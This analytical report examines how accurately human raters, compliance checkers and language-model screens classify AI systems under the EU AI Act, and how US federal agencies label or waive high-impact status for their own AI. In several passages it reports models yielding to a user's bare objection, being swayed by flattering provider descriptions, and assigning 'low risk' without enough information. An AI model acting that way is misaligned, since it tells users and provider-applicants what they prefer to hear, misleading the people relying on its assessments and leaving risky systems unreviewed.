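- If users answer "low" whenever they are unsure, they catch 19 of the 40 high-risk systems, a sensitivity of 48%. Of the 86 systems they pass, 21 (24%) are missed high-risk uses.
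- If they answer "high" whenever they are unsure, they catch all 40 and raise 21 false alarms among the 65 low-risk systems.

appliedAI assumed that companies would choose "high" when in doubt, to be safe. But it also reported hearing from vendors that customers were very reluctant to use AI that might be high-risk, and that gives a vendor a commercial reason to settle doubts the other way. The European institutions, in appliedAI's account, leaned towards the lower tier for most of the unclear cases.

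Hauer and colleagues measured doubt more directly by letting raters answer "not sure". At least one of the three raters did so in 139 of the 514 cases (27%). All three chose the same tier without discussion in 311 cases (60.5%), compared with the 26% the team calculated for random answers. The team considered this agreement very high, given that the case descriptions were not written with the AI Act in mind.

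On average, any two of the raters gave the same answer 72% of the time. Two people answering at random, in the proportions of the final tiers, would match about 48% of the time. Following the logic of Krippendorff's alpha, the chance-corrected agreement is 1 − 0.28/0.52, or a little under 0.5. The 28% disagreement rate also means that at least 14% of the raters' first answers were wrong or undecided, even though the raters were specialists studying the Act.

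The raters' agreement rate and number of "not sure" answers did not change significantly as they worked through the list. The computer scientists tended to have trouble with references to other laws, while the legal scholar had trouble working out what some systems did. The raters usually resolved disagreements quickly by talking, and when they couldn't, longer discussions rarely helped. Of the 21 unresolved cases, eight were about the meaning of "safety component" and six were about whether a system "interacts" with people.

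Hauer and colleagues reported only agreement among raters. They could also have used the agreed tiers as a rough reference standard and compared each rater's first answers with them. That would have shown how often a specialist working alone put a high-risk project in too low a tier.

### An experiment with a decision tree

Hanif, Constantino and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, scored people against set answers. They recruited 16 people who worked on AI, of whom seven had a legal background and 13 worked in universities. Each participant read the relevant articles of the 2021 draft and sorted four cases into its four tiers. They then sorted four different cases using a decision tree of 20 questions, of which any one case needed at most 12. The team rotated the cases so that eight people sorted each one without the tree and the other eight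 sorted it with the tree.

Hanif and colleagues called four of the cases obvious, because the draft itself dealt with them:

- a spam filter (minimal risk)
- a chatbot (limited risk)
- software that recognises patients' emotions (high risk)
- remote biometric identification of political protesters (unacceptable risk)

The other four came from articles about hard-to-classify cases. They were a device that detects a truck driver's fatigue and plays a sound to keep the driver going, social robots for children with autism, speech transcription, and software that scores the risk of reoffending. The team calculated accuracy only for the obvious cases because the hard ones had no settled answer.

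| | Without the tree | With the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on obvious cases, everyone | 21 of 32 (65.6%) | 23 of 32 (71.9%) |
| Correct, legal background | 10 of 14 (71.4%) | 11 of 14 (78.6%) |
| Correct, no legal background | 11 of 18 (61.1%) | 12 of 18 (66.7%) |
| Alpha on obvious cases, everyone | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Alpha, legal background | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Alpha, no legal background | 0.27 | 0.45 |
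| Alpha on hard cases, everyone | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Alpha, legal background | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Alpha, no legal background | 0.16 | −0.03 |

Hanif and colleagues concluded that the tree improves accuracy, but the improvement was only two correct answers out of 32. Chance could easily produce a change of this size, since the 95% confidence interval around 23 correct answers out of 32 runs from a little over 50% to about 85%. They also reported that participants with legal training gained more than the others (7.1 percentage points against 5.6), but each group gained one correct answer. The percentages differ only because the legally trained group gave 14 answers and the other group gave 18.

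The design also slightly favoured the tree. Hanif and colleagues acknowledge that everyone used it in the second round, after some practice. Because of the rotation, two participants with legal training saw all four obvious cases with the tree and none without it.

The overall accuracy is probably the more useful number. Even with the tree and the relevant articles in front of them, people who work on AI misclassified more than a quarter of the cases that the draft itself discussed. This figure counts every wrong tier equally, so it is not a miss rate. Calling a chatbot high-risk lowers accuracy as much as calling emotion recognition limited-risk.

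Agreement was poor throughout. Krippendorff usually advises treating an alpha above 0.8 as satisfactory and one between 0.67 and 0.8 as good enough for tentative conclusions, and no group came near 0.67. The tree increased agreement among people without legal training on the obvious cases but reduced agreement in every group on the hard ones, though with so few ratings some of this may be noise.

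A plausible reason for the split on the hard cases is the tree's first question, which asks whether the system could cause significant harm to fundamental rights and Union values. Answering it requires a large value judgement, and every later step depends on the answer. One participant with legal training wondered when harm becomes "significant", and several with a background in ethics tended to classify every system as prohibited. Hanif and colleagues suggest that people who knew the law classified by intuition, and that the tree made their answers diverge.

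### Patient emotion recognition

Nearly half of the people who used the decision tree put the patient emotion recognition system in the limited-risk tier, although the reference answer was high risk. They reasoned that a system designed to help patients would not seriously breach anyone's rights. The others agreed that it helped patients but thought it could still violate their rights.

This is a direct observation of people missing a high-risk use. Others describing their own projects would naturally reason the same way, because most teams believe their product helps people. The AI Act doesn't let a provider subtract benefits from risks when choosing a tier, but a broad question about harm encourages people to do so.

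This observation is limited evidence because it concerns one case and eight raters, and the set answer is open to dispute. Hauer and colleagues describe the 2021 draft as dealing with emotion recognition mainly in its article on transparency duties, and they counted five projects under that provision without rating them high-risk. A participant could therefore have defended the answer "limited" from the text. The adopted Act names emotion recognition in Annex III, so the set answer fits today's law better than the draft the participants were reading. Some of the apparent misses may reflect an error in the set answer.

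The other wrong answers are harder to explain. If at most four of the eight raters got the emotion recognition case wrong, then at least five of the nine wrong answers raters gave when using the tree were about the spam filter, the chatbot or the protesters. Hanif and colleagues don't discuss any disagreement about those three cases, and their accuracy figure doesn't separate answers that chose too low a tier from those that chose too high a tier.

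On the hard cases, people erred or differed in both directions:

- Some thought the fatigue device belonged in the high tier because it could benefit drivers and employers. Others thought that pushing tired people to keep driving violated their dignity, and called it prohibited, which was also the answer in the literature.
- Raters placed the robots for children with autism anywhere from limited to unacceptable risk. The disagreement was partly about whether the children counted as a vulnerable group whom the system might exploit.
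- Nobody using the tree rated speech transcription as high-risk, though the literature allowed for either high or minimal risk.
- For the reoffending software, the argument was between high risk and prohibition, so either answer would have led to close scrutiny.

The tree saved time for seven of the eight participants who didn't know the draft, but all eight who already knew the draft took longer with the tree. On average, participants took 103 seconds per case with the tree and 96 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

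All 16 participants said the tree had helped them, and some said it organised their thinking. Two would still want a lawyer to check the result. That all 16 found the tree helpful despite a gain of only two correct answers is a reason not to rely on user feedback when judging a screen. People notice that a form is clear and quick, but they rarely find out that it gave them the wrong tier.

### Employees classifying their own systems

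Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied 78 employees of one company with more than 100,000 staff, who more closely resemble the people who fill in such forms at work. The employees used a web tool that the researchers had built from the final text of the Act, and two legal experts checked its logic.

Eleven employees went through the questions on a video call while at least two researchers watched. Each brought a real system from their own work, such as software that detects fights in train camera footage or robots that take apart electric car batteries. Another 67 then used the tool alone. It recorded how long they spent on each question and which help buttons they clicked, and they filled in a questionnaire afterwards.

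Schnitzer and colleagues measured confidence and difficulty. They did not measure accuracy, because nobody independently established the correct tier for each system. They also could not measure agreement, because the employees did not classify a common set of cases. The researchers saw several people reach the wrong tier because they misunderstood a term, but gave no count. Their data therefore do not fully justify their conclusion that definitions, examples and expert contacts support "more consistent classification outcomes".

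What they show well is where people get stuck:

- **"AI system".** Users often could not tell whether their software fell under the Act at all. The Commission published guidance on this definition in February 2025, after the researchers had collected their data, but Schnitzer and colleagues think that it leaves some doubts.
- **"Safety component".** The Act's definition differed from those in other EU laws, including the machinery regulation. An engineer who knows the machinery rules could apply the wrong definition and never notice. (The July 2026 amendment has since changed the Act's definition.)
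- **Product law.** Users had to know whether any of 20 EU product laws required an outside check of their product. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine of them named this one.
- **Unfinished or broad products.** People struggled to classify systems with many functions, or systems whose features the team had not yet settled.

Screening can easily miss high-risk uses when people make errors about product law. Someone who doesn't know that a law applies will tick "none of the above", and the completed form will show no sign of the mistake.

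The wording of questions sometimes caused the opposite error. When the tool listed the prohibited practices, several people answered according to how someone could misuse their system, although the question was about its intended purpose. Almost any camera system could help a secret police force, so this reading will produce false alarms. Schnitzer and colleagues blame the drafting of Article 5, which focuses on actions and their outcomes, while the high-risk rules describe types of system.

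Telling users to ignore misuse would be a simple correction, but it would clash with the Commission's position on general-purpose assistants. A form therefore has to separate the uses a provider invites from those someone might merely imagine, a distinction that may not be obvious to people without legal training.

In the questionnaire, having an expert to contact received the highest rating of any kind of support, but only six of the 67 users (9%) opened the contact details. At least 15 of the 21 people who reported difficulty therefore carried on without opening them.

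Some of those 15 may have found their answer in the definitions and examples, which users opened most often, or asked a colleague. Schnitzer and colleagues interpret the ratings to mean that people value an expert when they need one and are indifferent otherwise, but they warn that unsure users may proceed with a wrong answer. An organisation that relies on a "contact us" button to bring doubtful cases to its legal team will probably hear about only a minority of them.

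Half of the observed employees who answered a follow-up survey felt confident using the tool without help. A quarter said the wording had caused them difficulty, but the share would probably be higher among people working alone, because the researchers sometimes explained the questions during the sessions.

### Public compliance checkers

Small companies without a legal department can use free websites meant to identify the risk tier of their AI systems. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 of these tools in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, which they describe as the first study of its kind. The tools came from companies, non-profits, academics, an individual developer and the European Commission. The most popular, run by a non-profit, had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

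Eight of the 12 checkers were questionnaires, and Tao and colleagues ran all eight on the same six invented scenarios, which produced 48 reports. The scenarios were emotion recognition at work, CV screening, a shopping chatbot, a provider of a general-purpose model, a spam filter and a model used only for research. The researchers chose each scenario to represent a particular branch of the Act, so none resembles the borderline cases that lawyers disagree about. They declined to set a legally correct answer for every report, reasoning that the rules depend on detailed facts. Their study shows how the checkers can go wrong, but it gives no error rate.

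In one of their examples, the wording of a question changes the tier. In the TÜV Risk Navigator, ticking "real-time biometric identification" led to a "prohibited" result, although the ban concerns law enforcement. A private company could get past the question only by ticking "none of the practices mentioned", which was untrue. A checker from the company trail asked about real-time remote identification "in public places for law enforcement", so the same company could answer honestly and continue. The first wording causes false alarms. Honest users also learn from it that they must sometimes answer falsely to get a sensible result, and they may then do so on other questions.

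Tao and colleagues found that none of the 12 checkers tested whether a user's answers were complete or consistent before giving a result. A user could say that a tool has nothing to do with employment, then describe it as ranking job applicants, and get no warning. The researchers also warn that users can leave out facts or choose vague descriptions until the result is favourable, but they did not measure how often this happens.

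One of the two conversational checkers, a customised version of ChatGPT, was less stable than the questionnaires. Given the same scenario and prompt, it returned "prohibited" when it ran on GPT-4o and "high-risk" when it ran on GPT-5. In another conversation, it changed its answer from "prohibited" to "high-risk" after the user objected. "High-risk" was correct both times. But a user's objection could also change a correct "high" to an incorrect "low", and applicants are more likely to object to a high rating than to a low one.

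The reports were often vague. Tao and colleagues found that, on average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedging word such as "may" or "likely", based on a standard list of 213 cues. Some hedging is right, since a checker doesn't know all the facts, but the reports often left out which missing fact would settle the question.

The reports contained more hedging where the answer should have been "low". On average, 49% of sentences in the CV-screening reports contained a hedge, against 73% in the spam filter reports. Three of the eight questionnaires, including the Commission's own, produced spam filter reports with a hedge in every sentence. A company with a harmless product therefore receives a result that sounds uncertain, and it may learn to ignore such warnings before it asks about a product that deserves them.

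## Do language models sort AI uses more reliably?

A language model can read a product page or a manual, so a screen built on one does not depend on somebody ticking the right box. In the largest published test on AI Act tiers, models missed no high-risk company. In an experiment by Hanif and colleagues, people using a decision tree got about 72% of the obvious cases right. These results don't show that models are better, because no published study seems to have tested models and people on the same uses, and the finding of no misses depends heavily on how the testers decided the right answers.

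### How a model-based screen works

The fullest public description of such a screen comes from appliedAI Institute for Europe, which built one for its 2026 study of German startups. It works in four steps:

1. A model with web search reads a company's website and writes a description of each AI use. It covers the intended purpose, sector, autonomy, effect on individuals, data, users, whether the system keeps adapting after launch, and whether it is critical to safety.
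2. A long prompt, drafted by lawyers and AI specialists, sets out the Act's criteria. A model works through them, picks one of seven labels, gives its reasons and notes any missing information.
3. Five models from different companies do this separately, and the most common label wins.
4. Two people check the winning label and can overwrite it.

The vote is meant to compensate for inconsistent answers from any single model. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) found in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* that the leading models of the time sometimes changed sides when asked the same question again. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) reports similar instability when the wording of the prompt varies. A vote reduces the effect of errors that differ from model to model, but it can't correct an error that all five make because they read the same incomplete description.

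The counting rule can also put a use in the wrong tier. Three of the institute's seven labels are kinds of high-risk (the product route, Annex III, and high-risk with transparency duties), and the program counts each one separately. Suppose two of five models output "Annex III", one outputs "product route" and two output "low-risk". Three of the five output a high-risk label, but "Annex III" and "low-risk" tie. The program settles ties in favour of the lower tier, which the institute calls conservative, so it classifies the use as low-risk. A screen meant to catch risky uses should add up the high-risk labels first and settle ties in favour of the higher tier.

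### The test on 628 startups

The institute's models labelled 2,451 uses from 628 startups, and each startup counted at the level of its riskiest use. The reviewers could not settle 69 startups. Of the remaining 559, they put 142 (25.4%) in the high-risk tier, 147 (26.3%) under transparency duties only and 270 (48.3%) in the low tier. The institute then compared these final labels with the models' labels:

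| Final label after review | Models: high-risk | Models: transparency duties | Models: low-risk | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 142 | 0 | 0 | 142 |
| Transparency duties | 6 | 140 | 1 | 147 |
| Low-risk | 49 | 2 | 219 | 270 |
| All | 197 | 142 | 220 | 559 |

The models' classifications matched the final label for 501 of the 559 startups (89.6%). They missed no high-risk startup (100% sensitivity) but wrongly flagged 55 others as high-risk (87% specificity). At face value, an organisation could send the 197 flagged startups to its lawyers and skip the other 362 without missing a high-risk one.

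The final labels are the weak point because the two reviewers started from the models' label, which became the right answer if both accepted it. This is incorporation bias in the strict sense. The institute says it chose not to use stronger methods because it wanted an exploratory map, not regulatory certainty.

The reviewers changed 58 labels, but 57 of the changes lowered the tier. Only one raised it, moving a startup from low-risk to transparency duties. The models may have been overcautious, as the institute concludes. But it is also easier to reject a weak argument for "high" than to notice what a fluent explanation of "low" leaves out. If the reviewers overlooked high-risk uses at 5% of the 362 startups that the models passed, there would be 18 misses, and the true sensitivity would be 89%.

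Counting by startup hides more errors. If a startup sells a CV ranker and a medical device, and the models flag the device but miss the ranker, the table records a correct answer. The reviewers may not have seen the ranker either, because the institute says they checked "600-plus use cases", which is about one per startup. Counting by startup also inflates the false alarm rate. A model that wrongly flags 5% of harmless uses would flag about 19% of harmless startups with four uses each, which is close to the 18% in the table (49 of 270).

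The models and reviewers also relied on the same public information, mostly marketing pages that a model had summarised. The institute warns that such descriptions may be incomplete or too simple to show how customers use the product, so the reviewers may have made the same errors as the models.

Correct screening matters most for the 69 unresolved startups. One sells battery analytics, which could be high-risk if it performs a safety function. Another sells motion tracking to sports organisations and clinics, and its website doesn't make clear whether the software can identify people. Counting all 69 as failures would lower the accuracy to 80%. Depending on their true tiers, between 23% and 34% of all 628 startups could be high-risk.

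The institute also left out the Article 6(3) filter because no official guidance on it existed yet. This probably inflated its count of high-risk startups, and it meant the models were not tested on the step where a provider has the most room to argue for a low tier. The institute expected the Digital Omnibus to have little effect on its results because it thought the amendment only changed dates, but the adopted text also rewrote the definition of "safety component".

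The team refined the prompt when the models misclassified most uses of a given type, and it reports no test on startups that weren't used in these refinements. Accuracy on new companies would probably be lower.

The evidence for the false alarms is stronger than the evidence that the models missed nothing, because the reviewers found the false alarms even though they could see the models' label. The institute doesn't recommend leaving the decision to models, and calls human judgment "indispensable" for now.

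### Tests on invented uses

Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, avoided disputes about the right answer by choosing each scenario's tier before generating the scenario. They turned the Act's rules into flowcharts, wrote a prompt for each tier and had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, invent AI uses that fit it. A smaller model, mistral-small3.2, then sorted the 339 scenarios using retrieval, in which software looks up relevant articles of the Act and adds them to the prompt.

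Recall is the share of a tier's scenarios that the model placed in that tier, so recall for the high-risk tier is the same as sensitivity. Precision is the share of the scenarios the model placed in a tier that belonged there.

| Tier | Scenarios | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| High-risk | 86 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Limited | 84 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| Minimal | 99 | 0.97 | 0.29 |

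The model mislabeled about 10 of the 86 high-risk scenarios. The published figures don't show how many of these it put in a lower tier and how many it labeled "prohibited". If a screen sent both high-risk and prohibited uses to a full review, its sensitivity would be between 88% and 100%.

When the model called a scenario minimal-risk, it was almost always right, but it put about 70 of the 99 minimal-risk scenarios in a higher tier. The prompt may be part of the reason, because it told the model to consider potential misuse and civil liberties, whereas classification under Article 6 depends on intended purpose. Some employees in Schnitzer and colleagues' study made the same mistake on questions about prohibited practices.

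The scenarios are easier than real cases. One describes a "hidden-audio influence platform" that pushes shoppers towards expensive products without their awareness, and no vendor would advertise a product that way. Some labels are also doubtful, because Davvetas and colleagues based the limited tier partly on Article 10, which sets data requirements for high-risk systems. They present the run as a demonstration, not a proper evaluation, and call for legal experts to validate the dataset. A stronger model would probably score higher, but the score would still measure how well one model can recover the instruction given to another.

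A model may choose a tier even when the description is too thin to support one. In an earlier study, *Atlas of AI Risks* (Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2025), a model invented 138 uses of facial recognition and assigned each a tier. Three compliance experts from the researchers' company labelled 18 of the uses, and the researchers labelled the rest. The human raters agreed with the model on 90% of the 138 uses. In all 14 disagreements, they found too little information to choose a tier, while the model had answered "low risk".

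The 62 uses in the limited and low tiers appear to include those 14. If so, the model had no adequate basis for passing nearly a quarter of the 62. Nobody established the true tier of the 14, so they may not all be missed high-risk uses. But applicants in a hurry leave out details, and a screen that counts missing details as a sign of low risk will pass their projects. The appliedAI prompt handled this better because it offered "uncertain" as a label and asked the models what other information they needed.

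### Legal errors that remain

Newer models answer questions about the Act well. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested five specialist assistants and three off-the-shelf systems on 110 open-ended questions about it. The questions cover legal knowledge in general, not just classification. GPT-5.5 with retrieval met every criterion in the answer key on 89% of the questions. Two of the specialist assistants scored higher overall than all the off-the-shelf systems, mostly because their answers were shorter and their citations tidier. On correctness alone, they were level with GPT-5.5.

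The German company regenold, where all three researchers work, funded and ran the challenge. One person wrote the answer key, a second reviewed it, and another model, GPT-5.4, graded the answers. The company has a stake in the subject, and the paper advises buyers to demand this kind of evidence.

The two questions failed most often are about the Article 6(3) filter. The first is whether a system that structures or deduplicates information for an Annex III use is high-risk, and the second is the same question about a system that detects decision patterns. The answer key requires a clear "no", but most of the tested systems answered "not necessarily". The grader failed them in 45 of 48 judgments on the first question and 43 of 48 on the second.

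"Not necessarily" is the better answer in law. A tool that finds duplicate job applications is high-risk if it also profiles the applicants, and under the Commission's draft guidelines it can be high-risk if its output feeds a ranking. The point about profiling also appears in the scripted conversation that precedes each question in the challenge's harder mode. Virgolin and colleagues concede that these failures may partly reflect the annotator's preference. A screen tuned to score well on these two questions would let more risky uses through.

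Other failures were real omissions. In one question, a contractor that runs a region's gas supply adapts and rebrands a licensed AI system. Most answers left out some of the duties in the answer key, such as those of a deployer. Answers about systems already on sale often left out a special rule for the EU's large IT systems. GPT-5.5 with retrieval cited the right article for 98.5% of the expected references but the right paragraph for only 90.5%. The paragraph matters in a tier decision because Article 6 contains both the rule and the exemption.

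The harder mode also tested how the systems responded to being challenged. After each answer, a simulated user wrote, "I don't think this is correct", suggested that the answer might contain hallucinations and asked again. The score for GPT-5.5 with retrieval barely changed, but the score for the version with web search fell from 89% to 85%. The simulated user did not argue for any particular answer, so the test doesn't show how the systems respond when an applicant insists on a low tier.

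A correct verdict doesn't prove that a model applied the rule in its prompt. *Verdict Without the Rule* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on compliance cases from 20 areas of regulation and platform policy. The researchers then deleted the rule, swapped it for one from another area, or changed its "must" to "must not". The four general-purpose models changed their verdict in only 7% to 9% of these tests, and deleting the rule changed their accuracy by less than four percentage points.

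Sadhu and colleagues attribute much of this to easy cases, where the facts alone are enough to reach the answer. When a model did need the rule, its answers closely followed changes to the rule. The largest model tested, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, is well behind today's best, so the result may not carry over. It is still a reason for caution about a law that changed in July 2026, because a model given the new definition of "safety component" in its prompt may answer from the old text it saw in training. Repeating the deletion test on borderline products would show whether the definition in the prompt affects the answer.

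Other evidence on current models comes from related tasks. In *EADC* (2026), a test of how well models detect compliance risks, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored above the human baseline, while no open model beat the legal experts. In *Evaluating GenAI for automated EU AI Act compliance against human experts* (Cappelli et al., 2026), experts found an AI Act checker useful before an audit but weaker on questions that cut across several laws. The employees Schnitzer and colleagues studied also found such questions hard, so adding a model to the form may not correct their errors about product law. Finck (2026) argues in *The Measurement Gap in the Automation of EU Law* that no existing benchmark can show whether models interpret the law as lawyers do, because most tests measure paralegal tasks.

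### Descriptions that favour the provider

Providers write the descriptions used in screening, so a model needs to sort uses correctly even when the descriptions are flattering. No published study seems to have tested this on AI Act tiers, for example by describing the same CV ranker in neutral and in reassuring terms and comparing the labels.

The closest test concerns British adverts for cryptoassets. Sarkar (2026), in *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation*, took adverts that broke the UK financial regulator's duty to deliver good outcomes for customers and inserted statements such as "Client can absorb a total loss". A model judge's accuracy fell from 74% to 27%, but part of that drop arises because the original set also contained compliant adverts. The published scores suggest that the judge was already passing about half of the bad adverts,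 so the insertions probably reduced the share it correctly rejected from about half to a quarter. Each figure is based on a small number of adverts. For a second rule, that adverts must be fair, clear and not misleading, accuracy fell only from 96% to 92%.

The likely equivalent in AI screening is a sentence such as "a recruiter always makes the final decision". It sounds as though it should take a CV ranker off the Annex III list, but it doesn't, even if it is true.

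Models also differ in how lenient they are towards a provider's own account. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) asked ten models to rate how well fictional high-risk systems complied with the Act, based on documentation written from the provider's point of view. Three legal experts also rated each document, and the study compared the models' ratings with the experts' median. OpenAI's o3 mini rated 54% of the documents higher than the experts did and 2% lower. GPT-5 showed almost no bias in either direction on average. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh made it less lenient, but its ratings then matched the experts' less well. Agreement among the experts themselves was only 0.65 (alpha), so part of any gap between model and expert ratings reflects disagreement among the experts.

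Even a model that ignores flattery can only judge the facts it is given. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), it is unsettled whether authorities may look past a provider's stated purpose to how customers use an AI agent. If they may, a screen that reads only the provider's text can assign the wrong tier because it misses how the product is used.

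## What happens when public bodies classify their own AI?

The US federal government publishes a list of its AI uses with the risk label each agency chose, which companies almost never do for their own uses. Outsiders can compare the labels from year to year and sometimes read the reasons for them. Nobody has established the correct label for each use, so the list can't be used to calculate a miss rate. It does show how often officials decided that a presumption of high risk did not apply to their own project.

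### The "principal basis" test

The labels come from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo usually called M-25-21, from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies. The memo defines AI as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect, for example, people's civil rights, their access to jobs or credit, or their health and safety. It also lists 15 groups of purposes that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, detecting benefit fraud and screening applicants for federal jobs.

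An official can decide that a listed use does not meet the definition. The official must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing but does not need permission. The chief AI officer can overturn the decision at any time, OMB can ask to see it, and the agency must publish a summary with the justification. The procedure resembles the AI Act's Article 6(3) filter.

When an agency labels an AI system high-impact, it must test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment that an uninvolved colleague reviews, monitor the system, train its operators, and offer human review and appeals where appropriate. If it can't meet these requirements, it must stop using the system. Small, short pilots are exempt, and the chief AI officer can waive individual requirements in writing.

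The presumption is hard to apply consistently because its list covers only AI "that serves as a principal basis" for an agency decision, and the test for escaping the presumption is whether the AI serves as one. Read literally, the list excludes a tool that merely supports a decision, so the official has nothing to document. Two agencies could therefore report the same tool differently, one as "presumed high-impact but not" and the other as "not high-impact", and only the first would have to give the public a reason.

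OMB also describes risk more broadly than it defines the high-impact label. In the memo's section on risk management, it writes that risks can arise even where AI "merely informs" a decision. AI can also be high-impact when humans oversee it. But under a footnote, AI can be part of a decision process in a listed area without being high-impact if its output is not actually a principal basis for the decision. Most of the waived labels depend on that footnote.

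### What the 110 waived labels measure

AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a rebuild of OMB's data file for 2025, counts 3,611 uses at 41 agencies, excluding the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Agencies labelled 445 uses (12%) high-impact and put another 110 in the category "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact". They thus waived the label for 20% of the 555 uses they had presumed or designated high-impact.

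That 20% is a rate of waived labels, and some of the waivers are probably right, since the memo allows them for good reason. If all 110 were wrong and every other label was right, the agencies would have caught 445 of 555 high-impact uses, a sensitivity of 80%. The true sensitivity could be lower, because the other 3,056 uses may also contain misses, and no official flagged those for a second look.

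One possible example is at the Health Resources and Services Administration, part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which plans to have generative AI read nursing scholarship applicants' essays and do the first round of scoring. In 2024 the agency listed the project among its riskier uses. According to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*, the 2025 list classifies it as neither high-impact nor presumed high-impact. Deciding who gets federal benefits is presumed high-impact, though an official could argue that a scholarship is not a "critical" benefit. The project was still in development, so it had not yet affected any applicant.

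The waiver rate also varies widely between departments. In January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security listed 51 active uses as high-impact and 46 as presumed high-impact but found not to be, a rate of 47%, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*. HHS kept the label on two uses and waived it on 13, a rate of 87%. These two departments account for more than half of the government's waivers.

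The usual reason was that the tool only supports a decision. HHS uses Palantir software to extract facts about separated parents from the border agency's free-text notices. It called the system safety-impacting in 2024. In 2025 it said the tool was narrowly focused on extracting data and its output was not a principal basis for any relevant decision. That argument is reasonable for a tool that checks whether a form is complete. It is less reassuring here because staff use the extracted data to follow up on missing information about a child's parents, so an error could have serious consequences.

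A related HHS tool reads reports about the safety of children whom the government has released from its care. In its 2024 entry, HHS wrote that the tool would recommend which reports to deal with first. The 2025 entry, under a new title, mentions only extracting data and checking completeness, and HHS waived the label. The lower label may be correct if the tool no longer sets priorities, but if only the description changed, the software could still delay a child's case. An outsider can't tell which happened, because the same office supplies both the label and the description.

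ELITE, another Palantir tool, illustrates the same difficulty. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses it to find people to deport. Homeland Security waived the label on the grounds that ELITE's output is limited to standardised addresses. But according to the tool's user guide, as described in Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*, ELITE puts potential targets on a map, provides a dossier on each with a confidence score for the address, and lets agents pick neighbourhoods for raids by how densely the data cluster. A reviewer with only the inventory entry might well accept the waiver without asking the questions the user guide would prompt.

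### Why one department labels 59% and another under 1%

| Agency | High-impact | All uses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 215 | 367 | 59% |
| Justice | 114 | 314 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 55 | 238 | 23% |
| Energy | 29 | 340 | 9% |
| Health and Human Services | 2 | 447 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 1 | 425 | 0.2% |

It is tempting to read the bottom rows as evidence of missed high-risk uses, but several other things could produce this spread.

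The agencies' different work explains part of the gap. Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, while much of HHS funds research, pays for care or regulates it. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 166 uses at Veterans Affairs that support health and medical services, against 89 at HHS. It's still surprising that at most two of those 89 are classified as high-impact, because the memo's high-impact categories include diagnosis, treatment and the allocation of care in public insurance.

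The totals are not comparable either. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting*, agencies can report common office uses, such as drafting emails or summarising reports, in bulk. An agency that lists each one separately will have a longer list and a smaller share of high-impact uses than one that doesn't. Basic research is exempt, but research meant to produce a tool for the agency is not, and agencies have interpreted this rule differently over the years. NASA's list grew from 18 uses to 425 in one year. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*) that the growth came from reporting research projects the agency had previously left out, and that most of its AI is still in research. NASA initially flagged three uses as potentially high-impact but decided after assessing them that none qualified.

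Many of the listed uses are not yet in operation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counted 174 high-impact tools in development or operation at Veterans Affairs, of which only 90 were fully deployed by April. Agencies therefore classify some projects while they are still changing, which employees in Schnitzer and colleagues' study found difficult.

Veterans Affairs may also label too many uses high-impact. Government Executive (2026) lists among the department's high-impact uses a voice assistant for call centres and software that detects unusual behaviour on computer networks. Either could deserve the label, for instance if the voice assistant can block a veteran's claim. But some of the gap between the top and bottom of the table may come from over-labelling at the top.

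Each agency designed its own screen. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* describes a checklist at Energy, an assessment form at Labor and a committee at Transportation that advises on safety, rights and security. The Department of Commerce left the high-impact column out of its inventory. Langevin (2026) argues in *Who Governs Government AI?* that agencies will use this discretion unevenly because some have far more staff and expertise than others. Differences in procedure could therefore lead agencies to label identical tools differently, even if every official acted in good faith.

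None of this shows that HHS classified its uses correctly. FedScoop concluded that the published information doesn't show whether HHS is misclassifying uses, and HHS did not answer detailed questions from FedScoop. To test this, a panel would need to classify a sample of HHS and Veterans Affairs uses without seeing the agencies' labels.

### Labels that disappeared

Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses that appeared in both the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that carried a risk label in 2024, 175 kept one and 32 lost it, a downgrade rate of 15%. Only eight uses gained a label. The 32 downgrades include nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, among them software that sorts threats reported to FBI field offices. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Brookings matched uses by name, so it would miss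 a renamed project such as the HHS tool for child safety reports.

The rule had changed in between, but less than it seems. The Biden administration's 2024 memo already defined rights-impacting AI by whether its output was "a principal basis" for a decision, as Langevin's comparison shows. The list of presumed uses, however, then covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome. The 2025 memo put the narrower phrase into the list as well, so a tool that strongly influences a decision without being a principal basis for it lost its presumption. (OMB still uses the broader phrase in its reporting guidance, to decide which research projects agencies must list.)

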